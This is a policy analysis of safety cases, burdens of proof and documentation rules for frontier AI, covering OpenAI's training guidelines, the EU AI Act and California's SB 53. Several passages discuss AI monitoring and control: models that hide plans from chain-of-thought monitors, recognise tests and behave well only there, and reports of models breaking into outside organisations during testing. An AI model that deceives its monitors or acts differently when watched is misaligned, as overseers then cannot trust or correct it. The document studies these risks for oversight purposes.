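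The monitor reads the assistant's chain of thought, so the 3% assumes that the assistant hasn't learned to leave its plans out. Suppose an assistant that had learned to do so would get past the monitor in half of its attempts. If *r* is the chance that the assistant learned in training to hide its plans, the total risk is 0.02 × [0.03 × (1 − *r*) + 0.5 × *r*], which stays below 0.1% only if *r* is below about 4.3%.

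The 2% estimate also comes partly from reading the assistant's reasoning during tests, so the company would have less reason to believe it if the assistant had learned to hide its plans. If the chance of an attempt were then 10%, the total risk would be 0.0006 × (1 − *r*) + 0.05 × *r*, and *r* would have to be below about 0.8%.

Redwood Research's reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that OpenAI's accidental grading had taught its models to omit concerning things. With that figure, the company would stay within its limit in the first calculation (0.09%) but exceed it in the second (0.21%). It would therefore have to be more than 99% sure that training had not taught the assistant to hide its plans, which is a much stricter standard of proof than "more likely than not".

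All the percentages here are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate several of them. The calculation still helps identify which process claims support more than one step. A reviewer who treated the test results and the monitor as independent safeguards would miss that a single training error could weaken both.

### Does the burden of proof amount to a ban?

When people proposed in 2023 that developers should have to prove their models safe beyond reasonable doubt, some objected that this amounted to banning AI development, because nobody knew what such a proof would look like. Another worry was that strict rules would hold back a responsible developer and let a careless one get ahead.

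Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an August 2026 opinion column about American government tests of powerful models, makes a version of the objection. It argues that few people expect anyone to be able to truly certify a model as safe. People use the same technology in every industry, and safety tests depend on knowledge gained from past mistakes. Aircraft became safe over decades, as engineers and regulators learned from crashes. The column also acknowledges the worry that AI might be the first technology too dangerous to learn about in this way.

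One reply is that regulators don't need to require certainty that a model is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why their systems are "safe enough", which it defines as posing no unacceptable risk. Nuclear regulators set a limit on risk and review the evidence, rather than requiring proof that a reactor will never melt down.

Safety cases work only if developers and reviewers agree on what evidence is good enough. Clymer and colleagues recommended guidelines for how reviewers will judge a safety case, with firm standards where appropriate. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that in 2026 OpenAI argued for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Without such standards, a developer can't know in advance whether its evidence will satisfy a reviewer, and reviewers may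 reach different decisions on similar cases.

Setting a standard answers only part of the objection. A developer could probably show that a weak model falls below a limit of one in 100,000, because the model fails even the easier tasks an attacker would have to manage first. Developers can't make an inability argument for a highly capable model, and nobody has a test that would establish a probability that low. A rule with this limit would block such a model until researchers found better evidence. Critics can fairly call that a ban on the most capable models, though the rule would still allow many others. Whether the rule would be worthwhile depends on Kaplow's trade-off between the harm a rule prevents and the useful activity it discourages.

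The other reply is to require developers to prove that they followed their safety procedures, which is easier than proving that a model is safe. This also avoids a weakness of testing finished models. A deceptive model may recognise a test and behave well in it. A developer may find it easier to show that training gave the model no incentive to become deceptive than to design tests that a deceptive model can't recognise.

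But a law that required proof only of process compliance could allow a model that the developer's own results showed to be dangerous. Suppose the company with the coding assistant had to prove only the process claims in the table. It could prove all of them even if the trials had shown that the monitor misses 60% of deliberate flaws, because the claims are that staff ran the trials, not that the monitor did well.

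The law could prevent this by specifying in advance which results block release. For example, it could require the monitor to catch at least 97% of the deliberate flaws in a specified set of trials. The company could then use its records of the completed trials to show whether the monitor met that threshold. Drug regulation similarly requires a generic drug's bioequivalence results to fall within set limits.

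Even with a fixed threshold, the specified trials may not resemble real attempts. If a regulator writes the trials, a developer that passes them has complied with the law, even if the trials turn out to be a poor guide. A developer that has to make a safety case must also defend its choice of trials. A process rule therefore moves the risk of an inadequate procedure from the developer to the regulator, which usually knows less about the model.

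A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring a safety case and setting a high standard of proof for its process claims. The developer would then have to prove that staff ran the trials, and separately persuade a reviewer that the results justify the release. Drug companies already face both demands, because they must follow good manufacturing practice and show that the drug works.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

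On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that "structured safety documentation should be required" before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on the most capable models. Around the same time, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

A safety case usually concerns a system intended for deployment, as in the definition Feakins and colleagues use. OpenAI's guidelines apply safety cases to the training run, during which the model keeps changing. Evidence about one version of the model may not hold for a later one, so the developer has to keep testing the model and updating the case.

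The wording also leaves some doubt about when the document must be finished. OpenAI wrote of "continuing" a run, which could allow a team to start one before finishing the safety case. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes the requirement as also applying to starting a run.

#### Technical safeguards

OpenAI wants the documentation to cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. During training, staff and AI agents would look for and fix tasks that reward cheating, and graders would penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Developers would also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and set thresholds that block a run, according to The Indian Express. If staff set a threshold before seeing the results, a reviewer can check whether they followed it.

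The guidelines also state that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought. A training team could claim in its safety case that it followed this rule, but OpenAI found in its earlier scan that graders had seen chains of thought in some of its training runs. The rule is therefore of little use unless someone checks what the graders received. The section "Making records hard to invent or backdate" covers how a developer could prove what they received.

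Containment means keeping the model inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. OpenAI recommends repeatedly testing the sandbox by having versions of the model from frontier training runs look for gaps in it. It also recommends testing any service the model could reach during training, such as a stored copy of web pages. Bu reports that OpenAI also recommends keeping tamper-proof transcripts of what AI agents do in training, evaluation and internal use.

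The monitoring system should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, even if that means more false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had already said in August that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

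Both rules make a pause the default. Anyone who wants the run to continue has to respond to the alert, and nobody has to prove that the run is dangerous to stop it. Frequent false alarms could still undermine the rules, because staff who expect an alert to be false may acknowledge it without looking closely.

#### Operational practices

Bu explains that after a training team writes its safety case, another team member writes a dissent report. The dissenter looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. Clymer and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2024, with reviewers reading a "risk case" alongside each safety case, as though putting the AI system on trial. Haddon-Cave had earlier used "risk case" as a new name for a safety case.

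A dissent report could help counter the kind of confirmation bias that spoiled the Nimrod safety case, if the dissenter has enough time and information. But the dissenter works for the same company as the safety case's authors and may share their assumptions. The dissenter might also hesitate to write a report that stops a run many colleagues depend on.

Senior leaders then review the safety case, and any of them can veto the run. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. Those performance reviews could reward a leader for stopping a risky run, or just for finishing the safety case on time, which managers on the Nimrod project came to treat as the goal.

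Under a veto rule, a run continues unless a leader objects, so a leader who never reads the safety case allows the run to go ahead. If every leader must approve the run, one who has not read the case must either delay it or sign something they have not checked, as QinetiQ did for the Nimrod. Requiring approval is therefore not enough, but it at least leaves a record of who failed to check.

OpenAI's guidelines would give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case, and give auditors enough access to verify it. Developers would also need a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, but they would decide for themselves whether to pause. Clymer and colleagues went further and recommended that auditors keep investigating whether a safety case still holds and withdraw the system's certification if it does not.

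#### Investigating incidents

After a serious incident in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, OpenAI recommends that researchers look for the cause in the training process. They can remove one part of the training and see whether the behaviour disappears, or rerun the model from the same point to see how often it recurs. Staff would receive regular updates during the investigation and could request the original transcripts. The developer would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible, and afterwards publish its findings and the changes it had made.

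The guidelines also call for developers to be able to trace everything they have used a misaligned model for. A model can write training data for later models or grade their answers, so its faults can affect models whose own training followed every rule. Without a record of these uses, the team behind a later model could honestly certify that its training was clean, unaware that a misaligned model had contributed to it.

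#### What OpenAI called aspirational

OpenAI distinguished its guidelines from full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. It was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into fixed practices. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning training but not internal or external deployment.

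OpenAI's guidelines shift the burden of proof to the training team, which has to make its case within the company before it can continue. The company has no similar burden toward the public, since it writes the standard, its own leaders apply it, and nobody outside can block a run when the documentation is poor.

According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, training resumed on 1 October, three days after OpenAI published the guidelines. To check whether the company followed them, an auditor would need to see a safety case for each resumed run and evidence, beyond a date typed on the document, that it existed before the run restarted.

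The Insider's November report adds that any research task at OpenAI in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. This is a stricter default than a veto, because a task cannot run without one. OpenAI may therefore need many safety cases. Staff could write careful safety cases for the few riskiest tasks but might copy most of the others from a template, which would make approval less meaningful.

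OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders test some of the claims its safety cases depend on. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will assess whether training gave OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. The section "Outside reviewers, and who must prove what to stop a release" covers such arrangements.

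### When a claim about training turns out to be false

Anthropic and OpenAI each found their own grading errors. OpenAI could scan its old training runs only because it had kept the data. If it had deleted the data, it would have had less to disclose, and its claim that it did not grade chains of thought would have looked sound.

Anthropic's error also affected two models earlier than Mythos Preview. A safety case for either model would have contained a false premise if it relied on the grader claim. Auditors would then have reopened the case under the practice Clymer and colleagues recommended. OpenAI's guidelines would require a plan to pause affected training runs, but they don't cover models that customers are already using.

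A false claim does more damage when more of the argument relies on it. Like a safety case, Anthropic's risk report argues about how much risk the model poses, but, as Redwood Research noted, that argument relied little on the chain of thought. In the coding assistant example, by contrast, both estimates depended on the assistant's reasoning. A developer that cannot prove a claim about training can sometimes find another argument that does not need that claim.

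OpenAI may find this harder. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. So far, OpenAI has relied partly on chains of thought to identify these aspects.

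The researchers studied two abilities that could make a chain of thought less informative. One is solving problems without writing out any reasoning, which leaves a monitor nothing to read. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which a model could use to hide a plan. Models that had become better at predicting text in the first stage of training were better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes had the same effect. RL and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

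Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. None of the causes they identified requires a grader to see the reasoning. A developer could therefore prove that no grader saw the chain of thought and still not know whether the model could hide its plans. In the example, the developer's value for *r* would rise with each generation of models, even with perfect training logs. At some point the developer would need other evidence that the model was safe.

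## The EU AI Act: documents before a model reaches the market

OpenAI wrote its own guidelines on safety documentation and can change them at any time. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) legally requires some developers to produce documentation and sets fines for those that don't.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a product with a purpose, such as a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies build systems on top of it. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops either one and markets it under its own name.

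The Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

### A hiring program on its way to market

Suppose a company wants to start selling a program in January 2028 that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Hiring is one of eight areas in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which also includes education, policing and border control. This makes the program high-risk, so the company has to prepare several sets of documents before the first sale.

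The company first needs a quality management system of written policies, procedures and instructions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 17*. These must cover, among other things, how and how often staff test the program before, during and after development. An inspector can then check whether staff followed the procedures. But the Act does not require the company to write the procedures before development starts, so it could write them to match tests it had already run.

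artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 11* also requires the company to draw up technical documentation before the program goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation has to "demonstrate" that the program meets the Act's requirements. If it contains no evidence about accuracy, that gap is itself a breach, and an authority does not have to show that the program is inaccurate. American law on drug manufacturing works the same way.

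The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the file's minimum contents, including the program's purpose, its version and how it interacts with other software. The company must describe how it developed and tested the program, and include test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Annex IV requires a description of changes to the program but, unlike the American rules for drug laboratories, no audit trail, so a reader could not tell from the file alone if someone had backdated a test report.

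Article 12 requires that the program be able to record events automatically while it is in use. The log might show the date of each ranking, the version of the program and the application it read. The company must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, while Article 18 requires it to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the program goes on the market. If a rejected applicant complains two years later, the company may still have its test reports but no record of her ranking. The logs are meant to help people monitor the program in use, so they would not show what text a grader received during training.

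The program then needs a conformity assessment to determine whether it complies. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight areas carry out this assessment themselves, with no outside body involved. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that it designed and developed the program as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the program in an EU database, and can start selling it without an official having read the documentation. The company has to repeat the assessment if it later makes a substantial change to the program.

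The exception is biometric systems, such as those for facial recognition. Their providers can do their own assessment only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, must examine the quality management system and the documentation. Providers can usually choose which notified body to hire, so a lenient one might attract more business, as a lenient laboratory can in drug testing.

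Harmonised standards matter to the other providers too. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, as Smuha notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Suppose a standard specifies how to test a hiring program for errors that affect women more than men. If a company follows it, an authority has to treat the company's program as meeting the legal requirement that the standard covers, unless the authority has evidence that it does not. This presumption helps the provider, unlike those in the Product Liability Directive, which help the injured person. In a self-assessment, only the company checks whether it followed the standard.

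### The new dates

The standards and the national authorities that would supervise providers were both late. The Omnibus therefore moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI that is itself a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. The European Parliament passed the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

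If the company puts its hiring program on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties do not apply until it significantly changes the design. It could keep selling the unchanged program for years without having to prepare the file. A company that expects to finish in early 2028 therefore has a reason to release sooner and to describe later changes as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

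### When a provider decides that its system is not high-risk

Some systems in the Annex III areas do little that could hurt anyone. The classification rules in the European Commission's *Article 6* let a provider judge that such a system poses no significant risk. Suppose a second company sells a program that only converts job applications into a common layout. The program could be exempt because this is a narrow procedural task. The ranking program cannot be exempted because it builds a profile of each applicant.

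Before the program goes on the market, the second company has to document its assessment and register the program in the EU database. It also has to give the assessment to any authority that asks for it. Companies rarely have to write down why a law does not apply to them, but this rule requires it. The provider therefore bears the burden of production, and an authority does not have to start by working out from the outside what the program does.

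The provider can sell the system without first convincing anyone that its assessment is correct. An authority that later disagrees has to evaluate the system and find that it is high-risk. The authority can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

Under the original Act, the provider would also have had to enter a short summary of its reasons in the database. The Omnibus deleted that requirement a few days before it was due to apply, to make registration simpler and cheaper. The provider must still state which exemption it relies on and complete the full assessment before the sale. But a company that never wrote an assessment can now name an exemption, wait until an authority asks for its reasons, and then write and backdate them. The authority would have no earlier summary in the database to compare them with.

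Providers have also had to wait for advice on borderline cases. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft, open for comment until 23 July.

### General-purpose models

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which are those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. These providers must test the model, including by deliberately looking for ways to make it misbehave, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from cyberattacks. Releasing such a model under an open licence does not remove these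 duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. A provider that disagrees must give the Commission well-supported arguments that its model is an exception, and the model keeps its classification if the Commission is unconvinced. The provider therefore bears the burden of persuasion, unlike the company with the layout program.

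Annex XI lists what the technical documentation for a model must contain. It covers the methods of training and the main design choices, with the reasons for them. For models with systemic risk, DATUREX, a German data protection firm, reproduces the additional items:

- The provider describes its evaluation strategy and results in detail, including its criteria, its metrics and how it looked for the model's limitations.
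- It describes any adversarial testing, by its own staff or by outsiders, and any changes to the model through alignment and fine-tuning (further training after the main run).
- Where relevant, it explains how the software components fit together.

A provider could state in this file that no grader saw the chain of thought, but Annex XI requires only descriptions of the training, not the logs behind them. If the statement were an honest mistake, as it could have been at Anthropic, the rest of the file might not reveal it. The provider also only has to show the file to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, if the office requests it.

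### The Code of Practice and its model reports

The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help providers of general-purpose models comply. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. In 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

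A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter agrees to send the AI Office a model report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, how the company developed it and how it is supposed to behave. In it, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, when that reasoning would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead. The report also covers the evaluations and safeguards, and includes any reports from outside evaluators or a justification for not using outside evaluators. It resembles a safety case because it contains a claim, an argument and evidence.

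The company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results. Five samples would reveal a test badly designed throughout, but they would often miss an occasional fault. If the company had scored 10% of the answers wrongly, five random samples would all look correct about 59% of the time. The company also draws the samples itself, so officials have to trust that they are random. Officials can ask for more samples.

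The report must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable. Otherwise, the company could write its reasons three weeks after release and leave out any that had turned out to be wrong.

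The AI Office does not have to read or approve the report before release. If the company submits the report later than the Code allows, the model stays on the market by default. The Code has no penalties of its own, but the Commission can demand the missing information and fine the company for breaching the Act.

Signing the Code brings a smaller legal advantage than following a harmonised standard. A provider can rely on the Code to show that it complies, but according to the Omnibus recitals, codes do not create a presumption of conformity. A provider that has not signed, such as Meta, has to use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

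### Fines, and the price of a false answer

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. The maximum fines depend on whether the company provides a model or a high-risk system, and for a high-risk system the maximum is lower for misleading an authority than for breaking the rules:

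| Provider of | Conduct | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | Breaching its duties, ignoring a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| A high-risk system | Breaching its duties | €15 million or 3% |
| A high-risk system | Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request | €7.5 million or 1% |

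The higher of the two figures is normally the limit. A model provider has to have acted intentionally or negligently.

Suppose a provider of high-risk systems with a turnover of €2 billion skipped a required test, and an authority asks for the results. If the provider admits the breach, it risks a fine of €60 million. If it invents the results and the authority finds out, it risks another €20 million for the false answer, or €80 million in total. If the authority always imposes the maximum, lying carries a lower expected fine than admitting the breach when the chance of detection is below 60/80, or 75%. The FDA's policy of suspending review gave companies more to lose from lying. An EU authority can also make a provider withdraw its system, but it can do that for the breach alone.

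### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending two sets of requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned security, independent evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

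Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he writes that each request was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. He infers that the AI Office expected companies to have prepared their documents before enforcement began.

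In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the requests for information (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). She saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they had not tested enough. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which the two companies' models broke into outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies published voluntarily to be insufficient.

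Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the models were being tested when they broke in. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. If the exemption applies, the Commission can demand a model report on the finished product but may have no power over the training and testing the report describes while they are under way.

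By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine or finding of a breach against a provider of a general-purpose model. On 2 December, an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta requests for information about such apps the same day, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

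### The cost to smaller firms

A technical file costs about the same to write however many copies of the program a company sells. If it costs €100,000, a company with 2,000 customers pays €50 per customer, while a company with 20 customers pays €5,000 per customer.

The EU acknowledged in the Omnibus that the burden of complying had been "heavier than expected". It blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, so some of the cost came from governments' delays rather than from the duty to keep documents. A company that does not know what evidence an authority will accept may pay for more evidence than it needs, or for the wrong kind.

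Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger ones that the EU calls small mid-caps, can now use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Notified bodies must accept this form. Small and medium-sized companies that are independent of larger groups can also simplify parts of their quality management systems. For small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, the maximum fine for each offence is the lower of the two figures in the table.

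Lower fines make it easier to survive an honest mistake, but they also make forgery less risky. Suppose doing and recording the required work costs €100,000, and inventing the file costs €10,000. For a small company with a turnover of €5 million, the maximum fine for breaching its duties is €150,000. By the calculation in the section on courts, honesty is cheaper only if the chance of detection is above 90,000/150,000, or 60%. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million, and the threshold is only 0.3%. Small companies may have other reasons to be honest, such as customers who check, but the fine alone gives them little reason. The simplified form probably does less harm, because it reduces the cost of complying without reducing the penalty for lying.

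### Who checks the file?

The case for self-assessment is mostly practical. Europe does not have enough notified bodies ready to assess AI, and if every hiring program needed one, sound products would be delayed. Under the Omnibus, bodies that already assess other products can assess the AI inside them before applying for the new AI designation, which they must do by 28 January 2028.

Self-assessment has the same weakness as the Nimrod safety case, because the organisation that wants to use the product decides whether the evidence is good enough. The Act improves on this a little by letting an authority demand the file at any time in the following ten years. How much care that encourages depends on how often authorities do so. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment has prevented harm. To judge that, somebody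 will have to compare many files with what the companies did.

The AI Office has the most power to make that comparison when a company builds a system on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The Omnibus lets the AI Office's officials enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can order the company to preserve data and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. The AI Office can also reopen an investigation that ended with commitments from the company if it learns that the company gave it false information.

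These powers are well suited to searching for forged or backdated records, but they have limits. A company that trains its models in the United States may keep the logs there, along with the engineers who understand them. The AI Office also has only five years after a breach ends to fine a company, although the company must keep its documents for ten.

The Commission can request documents about a model and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. An evaluation can show that a model helps with cyberattacks even though its provider reported that it refuses. But officials still depend on the provider's logs or on someone inside the company to learn what a grader saw during training.

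The AI Office has begun to look for such people. It can consult a panel of 60 independent experts. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models. The Ranbaxy case also depended on inside information.

The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" and calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it sets no staffing number and leaves funding to the EU's budget negotiations. The FDA has far more inspectors and still could not check all the data it received. The AI Office supervises fewer companies, but a single training run can produce more records than its staff could read.

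## California's SB 53 and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must normally give the AI Office a model report by the day they put a model on the market. In early 2025 no American law required anything similar, and several companies released models before documenting them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, in a version it called experimental. It published the model card, its name for a system card, on 16 April, 22 days later. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and dated its model card 20 August, 42 days later.

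OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The next day OpenAI issued a new version of its safety framework. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI decided which models counted as frontier, so it could keep this promise without documenting GPT-4.1.

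People who used Grok 4 in July could not see what xAI had tested. When the card appeared, they still could not tell from its date whether staff had run the tests before or after the launch. By then, xAI had also had six weeks to learn which problems users had found.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly adopted a stricter law in 2024. An early draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have required developers to report safety incidents to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the bill would also have required safety procedures before training, annual third-party audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down completely. Some penalties would have depended on how much the developer had spent on computing. Requiring procedures before training would have helped most with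 late records, because developers could not have written the procedures to match results they did not yet have.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and he commissioned a group of experts to advise the state. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

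The legislature weakened the next bill, SB 53, before passing it. The August 2025 version still contained a section on independent audits (Stanford Law School, 2025), but the final law does not. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exception for false statements made in good faith, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. They dropped the requirement that developers publish their risk assessments for models they use internally. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

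### What a developer must publish

The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

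The framework must describe how the developer sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, reviews them before a release or extensive internal use, and involves outside assessors. SB 53 does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough, so a developer can comply by following a framework that requires little of it.

The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Because the act requires only summaries, a reader could learn that staff ran a test without seeing the test log.

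Under these rules, Google could not have waited 22 days to document a frontier model that it had opened to the public. Calling the model experimental would have excused the delay only if Google had given people access mainly to develop or evaluate it. Whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model would have depended on the computing power used to train it, not on OpenAI's opinion. Outsiders often do not know that amount, so the act requires the Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review of the definitions, whether outsiders can verify which models the definitions cover.

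The act gives developers more discretion over updated models. It requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a February 2026 dispute about Google that shows why this discretion matters. Gallagher wrote it for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises.

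On 12 February Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the group asked about them, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

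A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this model, and that the public had used it for seven days without a card. A higher score does not prove this, because a model can also score better by spending longer on each problem. Google could settle the question from its records.

SB 53 does little to preserve such records. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must then keep the unredacted information for five years. The act does not require a developer to keep the test logs on which a summary is based, or to prove when it wrote any document.

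### Who has to prove a breach

Only California's Attorney General can sue for a penalty under SB 53. A rival, a customer or a group such as the Midas Project can complain but cannot bring the case.

The act does not assign the burden of proof in these cases, so California's general rule applies. Under the state's Evidence Code, a party must prove the facts its claim depends on, normally by showing that they are more likely true than not. The Attorney General must therefore prove that a developer failed to follow its framework, and the developer wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

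The legislature did shift the burden of proof for whistleblowers. If a developer dismisses a safety employee who reported a danger to the Attorney General and she sues, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. The developer knows both why it dismissed her and what happened in its training runs, but the act shifts the burden only for the dismissal.

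A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. The good-faith exception applies only to statements, which must also have been reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a developer that wrongly stated that no grader saw the chain of thought might avoid a penalty if it had checked its logs and missed the error. If it had never checked, a court could find the statement unreasonable even though the developer believed it.

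Good faith does not excuse a breach of the framework itself, even when the developer honestly misread its own rules. The size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the act does not explain how to count violations. If a safeguard costs $5 million and skipping it is one violation, a company that weighed only this cost against the penalty would skip the safeguard even if it were certain to lose in court. Companies may care more about bad publicity or customers' distrust. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report faces no penalty under it.

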